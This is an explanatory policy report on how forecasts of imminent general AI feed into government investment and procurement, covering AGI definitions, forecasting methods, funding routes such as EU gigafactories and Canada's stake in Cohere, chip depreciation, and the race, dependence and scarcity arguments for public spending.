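# How Expectations of Imminent General AI Shape Public Investment and Procurement

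## What is being forecast and how public money is spent on it

Governments, defence ministries and publicly owned banks are committing large sums to artificial intelligence, and some justify the amount or the hurry by saying that general AI is close. General AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Governments also have other reasons to spend on AI. Over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), but only a handful have backed theirs with money for sovereign compute, meaning computing power that a state owns, controls or can rely on without another state's permission. Governments mostly present spending on sovereign compute as a way to avoid depending on others, which would concern them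 whether or not general AI were close.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, which people in the industry usually call GPUs. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the frontier labs. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in almost every field. A timeline is a forecast of when general AI will arrive. Forecasters do best to give it as probabilities over dates, such as "10 per cent by 2028, 50 per cent by 2036" (invented figures), because ministers can then plan for both an early and a late arrival instead of having to accept or reject a single date such as "2030".

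### What counts as general AI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term "AGI" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a researcher named Gubrud had already coined it. The paper begins by arguing that researchers have no clear way to define or measure general intelligence, so they cannot tell how close it is.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes eight definitions of AGI. OpenAI's founding charter sets the threshold at "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, measured with adapted psychological tests. On this scale GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest main model,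 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the largest gaps. A much more distant threshold is "transformative AI", which would change the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The forecast date depends heavily on the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may reflect a real difference between what AI can do and what employers get it to do. Part of it comes from the wording of the questions, which can shift survey answers on this subject by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

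*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a proposal by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind to define general AI by levels instead of a single threshold. "Competent" general AI performs at the level of the median skilled adult on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The everyday meaning of general AI fits "Competent" fairly well, and superintelligence corresponds to "Superhuman".

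A public buyer should also ask who set the test. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when a definition of general AI rests on beating people at tasks, the party claiming success also chooses the tasks. The result may still be sound, even though the company both set the test and graded it.

Forecasters who agree on a definition of general AI may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. A defence ministry may care most about when a capability first exists in somebody else's laboratory, while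 a health service buying software has little use for it until it works in a clinic.

### Four claims that officials run together

An official who says that general AI is coming may be making any of four claims: when it will arrive, what the next models will be able to do, how many accelerators developers will need for future models, or which rival country or company is ahead or soon will be. The evidence for each is different. For instance, anyone can test what an existing model can do, but a forecast date can't be checked until it has passed.

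The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) uses a forecast of general AI to argue for larger computing facilities. The Commission expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards general AI "matching human capabilities". The best supercomputers in its existing network of "AI Factories" have up to 25,000 advanced processors, and it said that leading the next wave would take far more. It therefore planned "AI gigafactories", each with over 100,000 processors, and called them essential for Europe to compete globally. The passage runs its claims about capability, computing power and competition together, so a reader could easily miss that they are separate. It gives no year for general AI, and only the words "next generation" suggest that it is near.

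A plan like this can be right about demand for compute and wrong about when general AI arrives. Suppose the officials behind it privately expect general AI by 2030, and it arrives in 2045 or never. Frontier labs may still spend the intervening years training larger models, because larger models write better software and customers pay for them. If each of those models needs 100,000 accelerators, the gigafactory will still be full. General AI could also arrive on time and need less hardware than a state had bought for it. The Commission itself noted that better training techniques had made models more efficient, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the amount of computing used does not determine the resulting capability.

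The EU's own legislation kept only some of these claims. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the legal basis for the gigafactories, repeats the expectation of a leap in capabilities in nearly the same words but omits general AI and the comparison with humans. It keeps the claim about compute, at three to four times the processors of the most powerful AI factories, and the claim about rivals, that regions able to build such models at scale will lead in innovation.

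### Five ways the money is spent

Governments fund AI through five main routes, whatever their reasons for spending. The routes differ in who loses money if the expected customers never appear and in how easily a later government can withdraw.

**Buying equipment** is the simplest way to spend public money on AI. In the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, published in June 2026, ministers promised £750 million for a national AI supercomputer due in 2030, including £400 million for chips. Taxpayers bear the whole loss if researchers and companies leave the machine idle, because no private owner shares it. The government can easily cancel before it signs the contracts, but after that it owns hardware whose resale value drops with every new generation. The government kept some freedom by splitting the chip money into £150 million for the summer of 2026 and £250 million for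 more specialised chips as the technology matures.

The same £150 million falls under **promising to buy**, because the chips were not yet on the market. An advance purchase commitment is a public promise to buy a product or service before it exists, so that a private firm will finance it. The British version binds the government to buy products that meet specifications agreed beforehand. The firm spends first and bears the risk that its product fails to meet them, but the state must pay for a product that does, even if it turns out to be unwanted. These commitments are deliberately hard to undo, since no lender would finance a factory on a promise that the next minister could drop.

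The EU can use the same method for computing time. Under the 2026 regulation, the Union may cover up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, either by owning that share or by guaranteeing to buy access time of equal value, for at least five years. Member states must contribute at least as much. The private consortium covers the rest and pays all the running costs, so if both public shares stop at 17 per cent, private investors have 66 per cent of the capital at risk. For the call that opened in July 2026, w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* (2026) reports a similar split, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money.

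**Lending** comes from development banks, which are publicly owned and lend or invest for policy goals as well as repayment. The European Investment Bank was considering about €1 billion towards a €3 billion computing project in France and Sweden by the French AI company Mistral, according to its *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026). The Nordic Investment Bank has made a much smaller loan of €22 million to the cloud firm Verda for GPUs and related equipment, part of a project costing about €132 million, according to its *Verda Cloud Oy* (2026).

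The borrower must repay the loan whether or not it finds customers. If it cannot, its shareholders lose money first, then its lenders. The EU's InvestEU programme backs Verda's loan (NIB, 2026), so the EU budget could bear some of the lender's loss. A bank cannot demand early repayment because its officials have changed their minds about AI, but Verda's loan runs for only four years, and the bank can decline to make another.

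A government that takes shares in an AI company gets part of any gain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) commits up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. Nvidia and other private investors are also investing. Shareholders are repaid only after all creditors, so the Canadian public could lose everything it has put in if Cohere fails. A government can in principle sell its shares at any time, but it would most want to sell when confidence in AI had collapsed and few buyers would offer a decent price. Canada protects itself by paying in stages, with regular reports on Cohere's commitments, which include 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. Britain also takes shares, on a smaller scale. Its Sovereign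 AI fund invested in a chip start-up in August 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026).

**Buying AI software** usually costs least and is the easiest to stop. Cohere also has a contract with Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, called it a very small piece of the C$2.17 billion the department planned to spend on federal IT operations in 2025–26. If staff do not use the software, the department has wasted the fee and can let the contract lapse. Stopping gets harder once offices have built their work around one supplier. Some software purchases come closer to funding research. The UK government has opened the first competitions under a £100 million scheme for British AI start-ups, and Sovereign AI, the body that runs it, describes the state as an early customer that helps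 companies prove their technology. A public body that pays for development in this way can lose its money on a product that never works.

### Why chips age faster than buildings

Much of this money is spent on accelerators, which lose their value quickly. New chips do more calculation per unit of electricity, so an old chip that still works can cost more to run than its output is worth. Buildings and power lines hold their value longer because they can serve the next generation of chips, though the cooling may need a refit.

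Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, has estimated the difference. Its model spreads a purchase over its useful life by multiplying the price by a capital recovery factor. For a discount rate *i* and a life of *n* years, the standard formula is *i*(1 + *i*)ⁿ / ((1 + *i*)ⁿ − 1), and a shorter life gives a higher factor. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility that houses them, so an owner has to earn back about $240,000 a year on each million dollars spent on servers and $130,000 on each million spent on the facility. A typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year in total, rising to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falling to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

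How long the chips last is disputed. Fortune (2026) compared buying GPUs to restocking a supermarket, but also reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, puts the useful life of the company's chips and servers at five to six years. Jassy has an interest in the longer figure because it raises reported profits. However, SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) independently concluded that GPUs stay useful for much longer than many people claim. The two views can be reconciled if, as experts in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated, a chip can train large models for 18 months to three years and then do lighter work for several more.

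How long a chip stays useful to a government depends on why the government bought it. Accelerators for university researchers may be useful for six years or so. Accelerators that a ministry buys in 2027 to train the model it expects to be general AI in 2029 have a shorter useful life, and if general AI comes in 2035, they will be eight years old. The building and the grid connection would still be usable.

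A mistaken forecast of when general AI will arrive does more harm to some purchases than to others, but only if the forecast influenced the purchase. Canada's announcement about Cohere is urgent in tone, but it bases its case on sovereignty and gives no date for general AI. The European Commission did invoke general AI, but the law that followed kept the gigafactories and dropped the phrase. A forecast determines spending when removing it would change the amount, timing or design. Otherwise, officials are citing it to support a choice they had already made for other reasons, and a press release may not show which is the case.

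## Where forecasts of general AI come from and how they have fared

Officials rarely meet a forecast of general AI in full. They meet a year, in a speech or on a consultant's slide, and then have to find out how somebody arrived at it. The year usually comes from a company leader, a survey of researchers, a forecasting platform, a trend that somebody has extended into the future, or the sums that large firms are spending. Sarma and colleagues reviewed these methods in April 2026 and found that nearly all of them give earlier dates than they did five years ago. They rated that shift a strong signal and any particular year a weak one, since general AI has not arrived and nobody can yet score the people who predicted it. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's text, which the human authors directed and checked.)

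### What company leaders say

Executives at frontier labs have information that outsiders lack, such as how well their unreleased models perform. Their forecasts usually give a year or a range of years, without a probability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". In January 2026 he said that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. The 2024 forecast can hardly turn out wrong, because "could" still holds if 2026 passes without powerful AI. The later forecast is easier to test, though people will argue about what counts as performing like a laureate.

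Labs also benefit when investors and governments believe their dates. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about a vague and distant future keep money coming in because nobody can check them yet. The paper is theoretical and openly critical of the industry, and its argument is strongest for companies that give no date. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made forecasts that name a month or a season, which outsiders can check.

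### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys usually ask AI researchers for the year by which they see an even chance of some milestone. For machines that outperform people at every task, the median answer was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a similar survey in 2023. The thirteen-year difference means that at least one of the medians was off by several years.

An official who looks up the 2047 figure today is reading opinions from 2023. A journal published the survey in October 2025, but the researchers answered it before most of the progress that people now argue about.

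AI experts do not seem to be good at predicting when general AI will arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whose work Sarma and colleagues cite, compared 95 predictions and could not distinguish the experts' from those of laypeople, or from older predictions that had already failed. They also observed, on limited data, that forecasters tend to place general AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they make the forecast.

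### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events and earn scores for accuracy, the median date for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site continuously updates its users' combined forecast, so it reflects new models much sooner than an annual survey can. Its users have a good record on short-term questions. Of the events they call 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent happen.

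That record may not carry over to general AI. A platform can only score a question that can be settled, so it has to replace "general AI" with a list of checkable tests, which is easier to satisfy than most definitions. This alone makes its forecast date earlier than a survey's. Real-money markets are also prone to thin trading because few people will tie up their money for decades, and a rich person with a stake in AI companies can then move the price cheaply.

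### Trends in compute and in capability

Some forecasters base their estimates on computing power. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. It uses estimates of how much computation a human brain does to calculate how much a developer would need to train a comparable AI, then projects when a developer could afford that much. Cotra's median estimate was around 2050. Analysts who put newer data into such models get around 2030.

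Estimates of the brain's compute vary by several powers of ten, which is the weak point of these forecasts. How much this matters depends on how fast training compute grows. Developers have raised the compute in their largest training runs four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, an estimate that is a thousand times too low makes the forecast date only about four years too early (log 1000 / log 5 ≈ 4.3). If money or electricity ran short and compute doubled every two years instead, the same error would make the date about twenty years too early.

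Other forecasters start from tests of what models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a job step by step. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. A horizon that is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months would be *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

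In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. A forty-hour working week is about three doublings away. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take 21 months, until September 2027. At one doubling every four months, which recent progress makes plausible, it would take 12 months, until December 2026.

However, the trend line extends well past the data. Most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026), so a forecast about week-long projects concerns task lengths that METR had hardly tested. Longer tests are expensive, since timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues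 (2026), who work at METR, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The most widely shared evidence for short timelines is therefore becoming less precise as models improve.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people also post the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although its tasks are in software engineering. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them. Epoch AI warned that progress might not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

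### Spending read as a forecast

The biggest technology firms are together investing over $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, according to Sarma and colleagues. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that this construction made up most of America's economic growth at the end of 2025. Firms with that much of their own money at stake have reason to think hard about the future, and nobody invested on this scale in earlier AI booms. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

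It is hard to infer from a firm's budget when it expects general AI, though. Suppose, for illustration, that one firm sees a 10 per cent chance of general AI by 2030 and thinks missing it would cost $2 trillion. It could justify spending up to $200 billion to avoid that loss. Another firm sees a 60 per cent chance but thinks missing it would cost only $300 billion, so it could justify spending up to $180 billion. An outsider who sees only these similar budgets cannot tell which firm thinks general AI is likely by 2030.

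Chips also have other uses. Dylan Patel estimated that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. The remaining two-thirds was for other buyers, some of which also train frontier models.

Evidence for these forecasts can also be circular. The firms that spend most are often the ones that forecast the earliest dates, so their budgets do not independently confirm their forecasts. If a ministry cites private investment as a sign that general AI is near, and investors then cite the ministry's programme, neither has provided new evidence about AI. Forecasts can also affect what happens. Moore's Law, for example, began as an observation about how fast chips were improving and became a schedule that the industry planned around.

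### Predictions that came due

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from able to do so. More recent forecasters have also moved their dates back. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

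The larger recent surprises have come from AI improving faster than expected. Researchers keep writing tests that they expect to stay hard for years, but Sarma and colleagues found that models often get close to full marks on the leading ones within two years. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on MMLU, a 2020 test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86 per cent, not far below the roughly 90 per cent that human experts score.

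Such scores are open to doubt because a model may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI paid for one mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced a result on it. Unsolved problems are better evidence because there are no solutions to leak. In early 2026 Epoch AI was still asking the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that carry a $1 million prize each. That October an OpenAI model solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The model took 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

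In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most confident quarter gave it at least an 81 per cent chance, and the least confident quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. Forecasts like these are often graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AI solves one by then, a forecast of 81 per cent would score 0.04 and a forecast of 30 per cent would score 0.49.

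A single event cannot prove that 30 per cent was a bad estimate, but the timing is harder to reconcile with that estimate. Spread evenly over fifteen years, a 30 per cent chance is about 2 per cent a year, and an 81 per cent chance is about 10 per cent a year. The event happened within about a year, which even the optimists would have considered unlikely.

Simple extrapolation also underestimated progress. In CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a 2025 talk at an MIT research centre, a speaker extended METR's trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. He projected that AI would manage a full day of intellectual work, at 50 per cent success, in early 2027. At the same rate, the five hours that METR measured in December 2025 would grow to eight by about May 2026.

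Forecasts that proved too early, like Simon's, mostly predicted that machines would do everything people do, while those that proved too late were mostly about particular tasks with checkable answers. An official who hears that AI has beaten every forecast should therefore check whether those forecasts were about particular tasks or about general AI.

### How OpenAI marked its own target

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI said that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, said that "according to our measurements" the company had met this goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that the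 company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

Fortune (2026) reported the widely circulated figure that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI adds up how long its agents run and divides by eight hours. One agent left running day and night beside each researcher would therefore count as three workdays each day, whether or not it produced anything useful. OpenAI itself cautioned that overall research would probably not speed up by as much as these figures.

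In July Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. Brown knows the work, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is less clear whether people have got better at judging them.

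In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents working without help finished 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

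OpenAI's definition of an "intern" calls for a system that can handle jobs of a few days, but it allows human direction and sets no success rate, so a system that finishes fewer than half of its four-hour jobs alone can still qualify. The definition is loose enough that a system that managed a three-day task one time in five, with a researcher correcting it, could pass, and so could a far better one. The doubling of the success rate from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months is more useful to an official than the word "intern", and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the failures as well. However, the company produced these figures itself and chose which tasks to count.

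### Anthropic's date, judged in December 2026

In March 2025, responding to a US government request for views on its forthcoming AI Action Plan, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". As of December 2026, the prediction had not come true, but it still could. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set a standard of Nobel-level performance in several fields, which gives some idea of what would count as powerful AI.

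Evidence from mathematics supports Anthropic, since a model that solves a Millennium Prize problem has done what the best mathematicians could not. AI research also provides good evidence, some of it from outsiders. Patel reports that METR's staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year before. They thought that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the gain. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. That estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it has the same weakness as OpenAI's intern.

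However, 26 per cent is far short of most of the work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report setting frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, where nobody specifies the question or the test of success. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. OpenAI, which has an incentive to be optimistic, does not expect to have an automated AI researcher until March 2028.

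On this evidence, Anthropic's statement already holds for mathematics and is partly true of programming and AI research. Nobody has shown it to be true in fields where results can't be checked quickly. Anthropic will probably miss its date unless the labs have much stronger models than they have shown. If it does, it will miss by much less than Simon did. A minister who had believed Anthropic in March 2025 would have been less surprised by developments in 2026 than one who had planned around the researchers' forecast of 2047.

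### The range of opinion in late 2026

Several well-informed people gave timelines in November 2026 that differ by more than a decade. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In July 2025 he had put the chance of general AI by 2040 at 60 per cent, according to Limitless Podcast.

Mathematics changed Patel's mind because he thinks AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models are best at. A lab mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, and it can find out by running an experiment. He does not think today's models are already general AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he called it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

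Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the median date for full automation at 2040. His forecast has also moved closer; a 2025 podcast with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Erdil and Kokotajlo debated the question in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and most of their disagreement concerns a feedback loop. Better AI finds ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips, which amounts to having more AI researchers, who then find further improvements. The loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, and dies away if efficiency less than doubles.

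Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect the loop to run for long, and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance of producing a huge jump within three years. Kokotajlo puts that chance at more than 50 per cent. He also thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, roughly the date he abandoned a year earlier.

The shortest timeline comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year unless somebody slows development down. Working at a lab does not seem to determine a person's timeline, since Erdil works at one and has the latest date of the four.

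| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows development | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50 per cent |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | General AI, by an easier test than most definitions | Median about 2033 |
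| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | 10 to 20 per cent |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |

Erdil appears twice because his two answers look so different. He sees up to a one-in-five chance of something extraordinary before 2029, but someone who hears only "2040" will take him for a sceptic.

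Kapoor and colleagues decline to give a date. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that need judgement. They also think that people and organisations change too slowly for new capabilities to transform society as fast as AI companies predict. They plan to repeat their experiment with open-ended research as models improve. If expert reviewers start accepting the papers, forecasters with long timelines will lose one of their best arguments. If reviewers keep rejecting them while AI proves many famous theorems, Patel's analogy between mathematics and AI research will look much weaker.

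## The arguments that lead from a forecast to public spending

A finance minister could fully believe that general AI will arrive by 2030 and still leave the matter to private companies. The case for public spending needs a further argument, and the public documents of 2024 and 2025 mostly use four: that a rival will get there first, that foreign suppliers may cut the country off, that chips and electricity will run short unless somebody reserves them now, and that even a small chance of so large a change justifies preparing for it.

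Changing the forecast date shows how much each argument depends on it. If general AI were certain to arrive in 2046, some premises would still hold and others would fail, and the minister could see which purchases had depended on the forecast.

### The race

The race argument combines the forecast with four other claims:

- Whoever has general AI first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
- A rival state is trying to build it and could succeed.
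- Public money would change who wins.
- Losing would be worse than the cost and danger of racing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for imminent general AI in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He argued that general AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) replied in Lawfare, a national security publication, that this date rested on assumptions that needed much closer scrutiny.

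In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will run some form of general AI project by 2027 or 2028, that the leading labs will more or less voluntarily merge, and that Congress "will appropriate trillions for chips and power". He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that superintelligence will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He insists that he is mainly describing what Washington will do, whether or not it should. But he also calls the project the only sane option, so a reader in Congress could easily take the prediction as advice.

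Aschenbrenner relies on two precedents for a government that reacts late and then spends enormously. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale bomb project began only in December 1941. In early 2020 American officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. But these precedents were chosen because the early alarm was right, so they cannot show how often such alarms are right. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a false alarm. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme missed its goals, and Japan never dominated AI.

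Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a public body that advises Congress on relations with China, proposed something similar. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI. The Commission wanted "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with funding for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system that puts American defence orders ahead of others.

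The Commission did not set a date or a funding amount for this recommendation. It defined general AI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. A lawmaker who had read forecasts that general AI was a few years away would therefore have been funding something that most of those forecasts did not cover.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, explained in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the proposed DX rating would put the government first in line for every accelerator Nvidia sold and every industrial transformer it needed, though it would not let the government seize private property. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the nearly 800-page report, even though one chapter covered AI competition in some detail. The Obsolete Newsletter,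 by a freelance journalist who opposes the race, called the Commission's evidence "threadbare". The recommendation itself offers no support for any of the claims in the race argument.

Ball doubted two of those claims in particular. He thought general AI might turn out to be like electricity, which every army needs but nobody thinks of as a weapon, in which case being first would matter less. He also thought America might lose a race run by governments, because China can build power stations and concentrate its chips in one place much faster than America can.

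The evidence supports the Commission's view that money could speed up AI development. Epoch AI estimated that a unified national project could, by the end of 2027, reach a scale of training that developers would otherwise reach at the end of the decade. The annual cost would be a smaller share of GDP than NASA received during the Apollo programme. Pooling existing computing power under one organisation would by itself gain about a year. However, these gains are relative to what America would otherwise have done, so they are little guide to its position against China if China responded with a project of its own.

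That possible response is the most serious objection to the argument. If both countries race, each may end up in the same relative position, having spent more money and with less time to check that its systems are safe. AI Now complains that warnings about all-powerful AI feed the idea of an arms race. Aschenbrenner replies that China will probably launch a formidable effort anyway, and that only a country with a clear lead can afford to slow down for safety. But his reply depends on keeping the lead, and he also says that security at the labs is so weak that China could copy the finished models. Until the labs fix that, public money for American training runs would help pay for China's models too.

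If general AI were not due until 2046, a rival might still be trying to build it and the winner might still gain a great deal, but rushing public spending would make no sense. Accelerators bought under a DX priority rating in 2025 would be several generations out of date by then, and hospitals and universities would have waited behind the government for two decades. Better lab security, basic research and a stronger grid would still be worth having.

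### Dependence

Governments without a frontier AI lab at home tend to use a different argument. They argue that essential services will come to depend on AI supplied by a few companies under another state's laws, that those companies or that state could withdraw it, and that a domestic supply would keep working if they did.

Some of the evidence for this comes from American companies. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) asked the government to tighten the limits on chip sales abroad. Under a rule the Biden administration issued that January, buyers in a middle tier of countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because it feared smuggling to China. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host a data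 centre with more than 50,000 American chips. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Within five months, the United States had restricted foreign buyers' future access and then restored it, and those buyers had no vote on either decision.

The Commission's DX rating would have caused a similar problem. If American agencies had first claim on every accelerator, buyers in Canada or Europe would have had to wait, so a policy meant to help the United States win a race would have given its allies a reason to stop depending on it. America also worries about its own suppliers. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the White House in an October letter for a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium, processed rare earths and raw semiconductor materials, partly to reduce American dependence on China.

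Almost all of the sovereignty argument would hold even if general AI were twenty years away. A tax office that runs on foreign software in 2030 could lose access to it that year, regardless of when general AI arrives. The forecast mainly affects how bad the loss would be, since losing a system that did most of a country's intellectual work would do far more damage than losing a chatbot. That may be why Canada could present its investment in Cohere as a matter of sovereignty without giving any date for general AI.

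A sovereign data centre is usually full of American chips, so a government that builds one to avoid depending on a foreign service still depends on foreign hardware. It does, however, have more time to respond if it loses access. A foreign company can switch off a cloud service in a day, but accelerators that a government already owns will go on running its existing models for several years while it looks for another supplier. This helps a government keep its services going, but it is much less useful if the government wants to train frontier models, because it would then need new chips almost at once.

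### Scarcity

The scarcity argument depends most directly on a date, because it compares how soon AI will need chips and power with how long they take to supply. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) makes this comparison. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could take up to two years to build, so one due to open by 2028 needs permits by 2026. Connecting a new power station to the grid typically takes four to six years, and American makers of transformers and circuit breakers can take about three years to deliver. On these figures, waiting until 2028 to see whether the demand is real would leave too little time to meet it.

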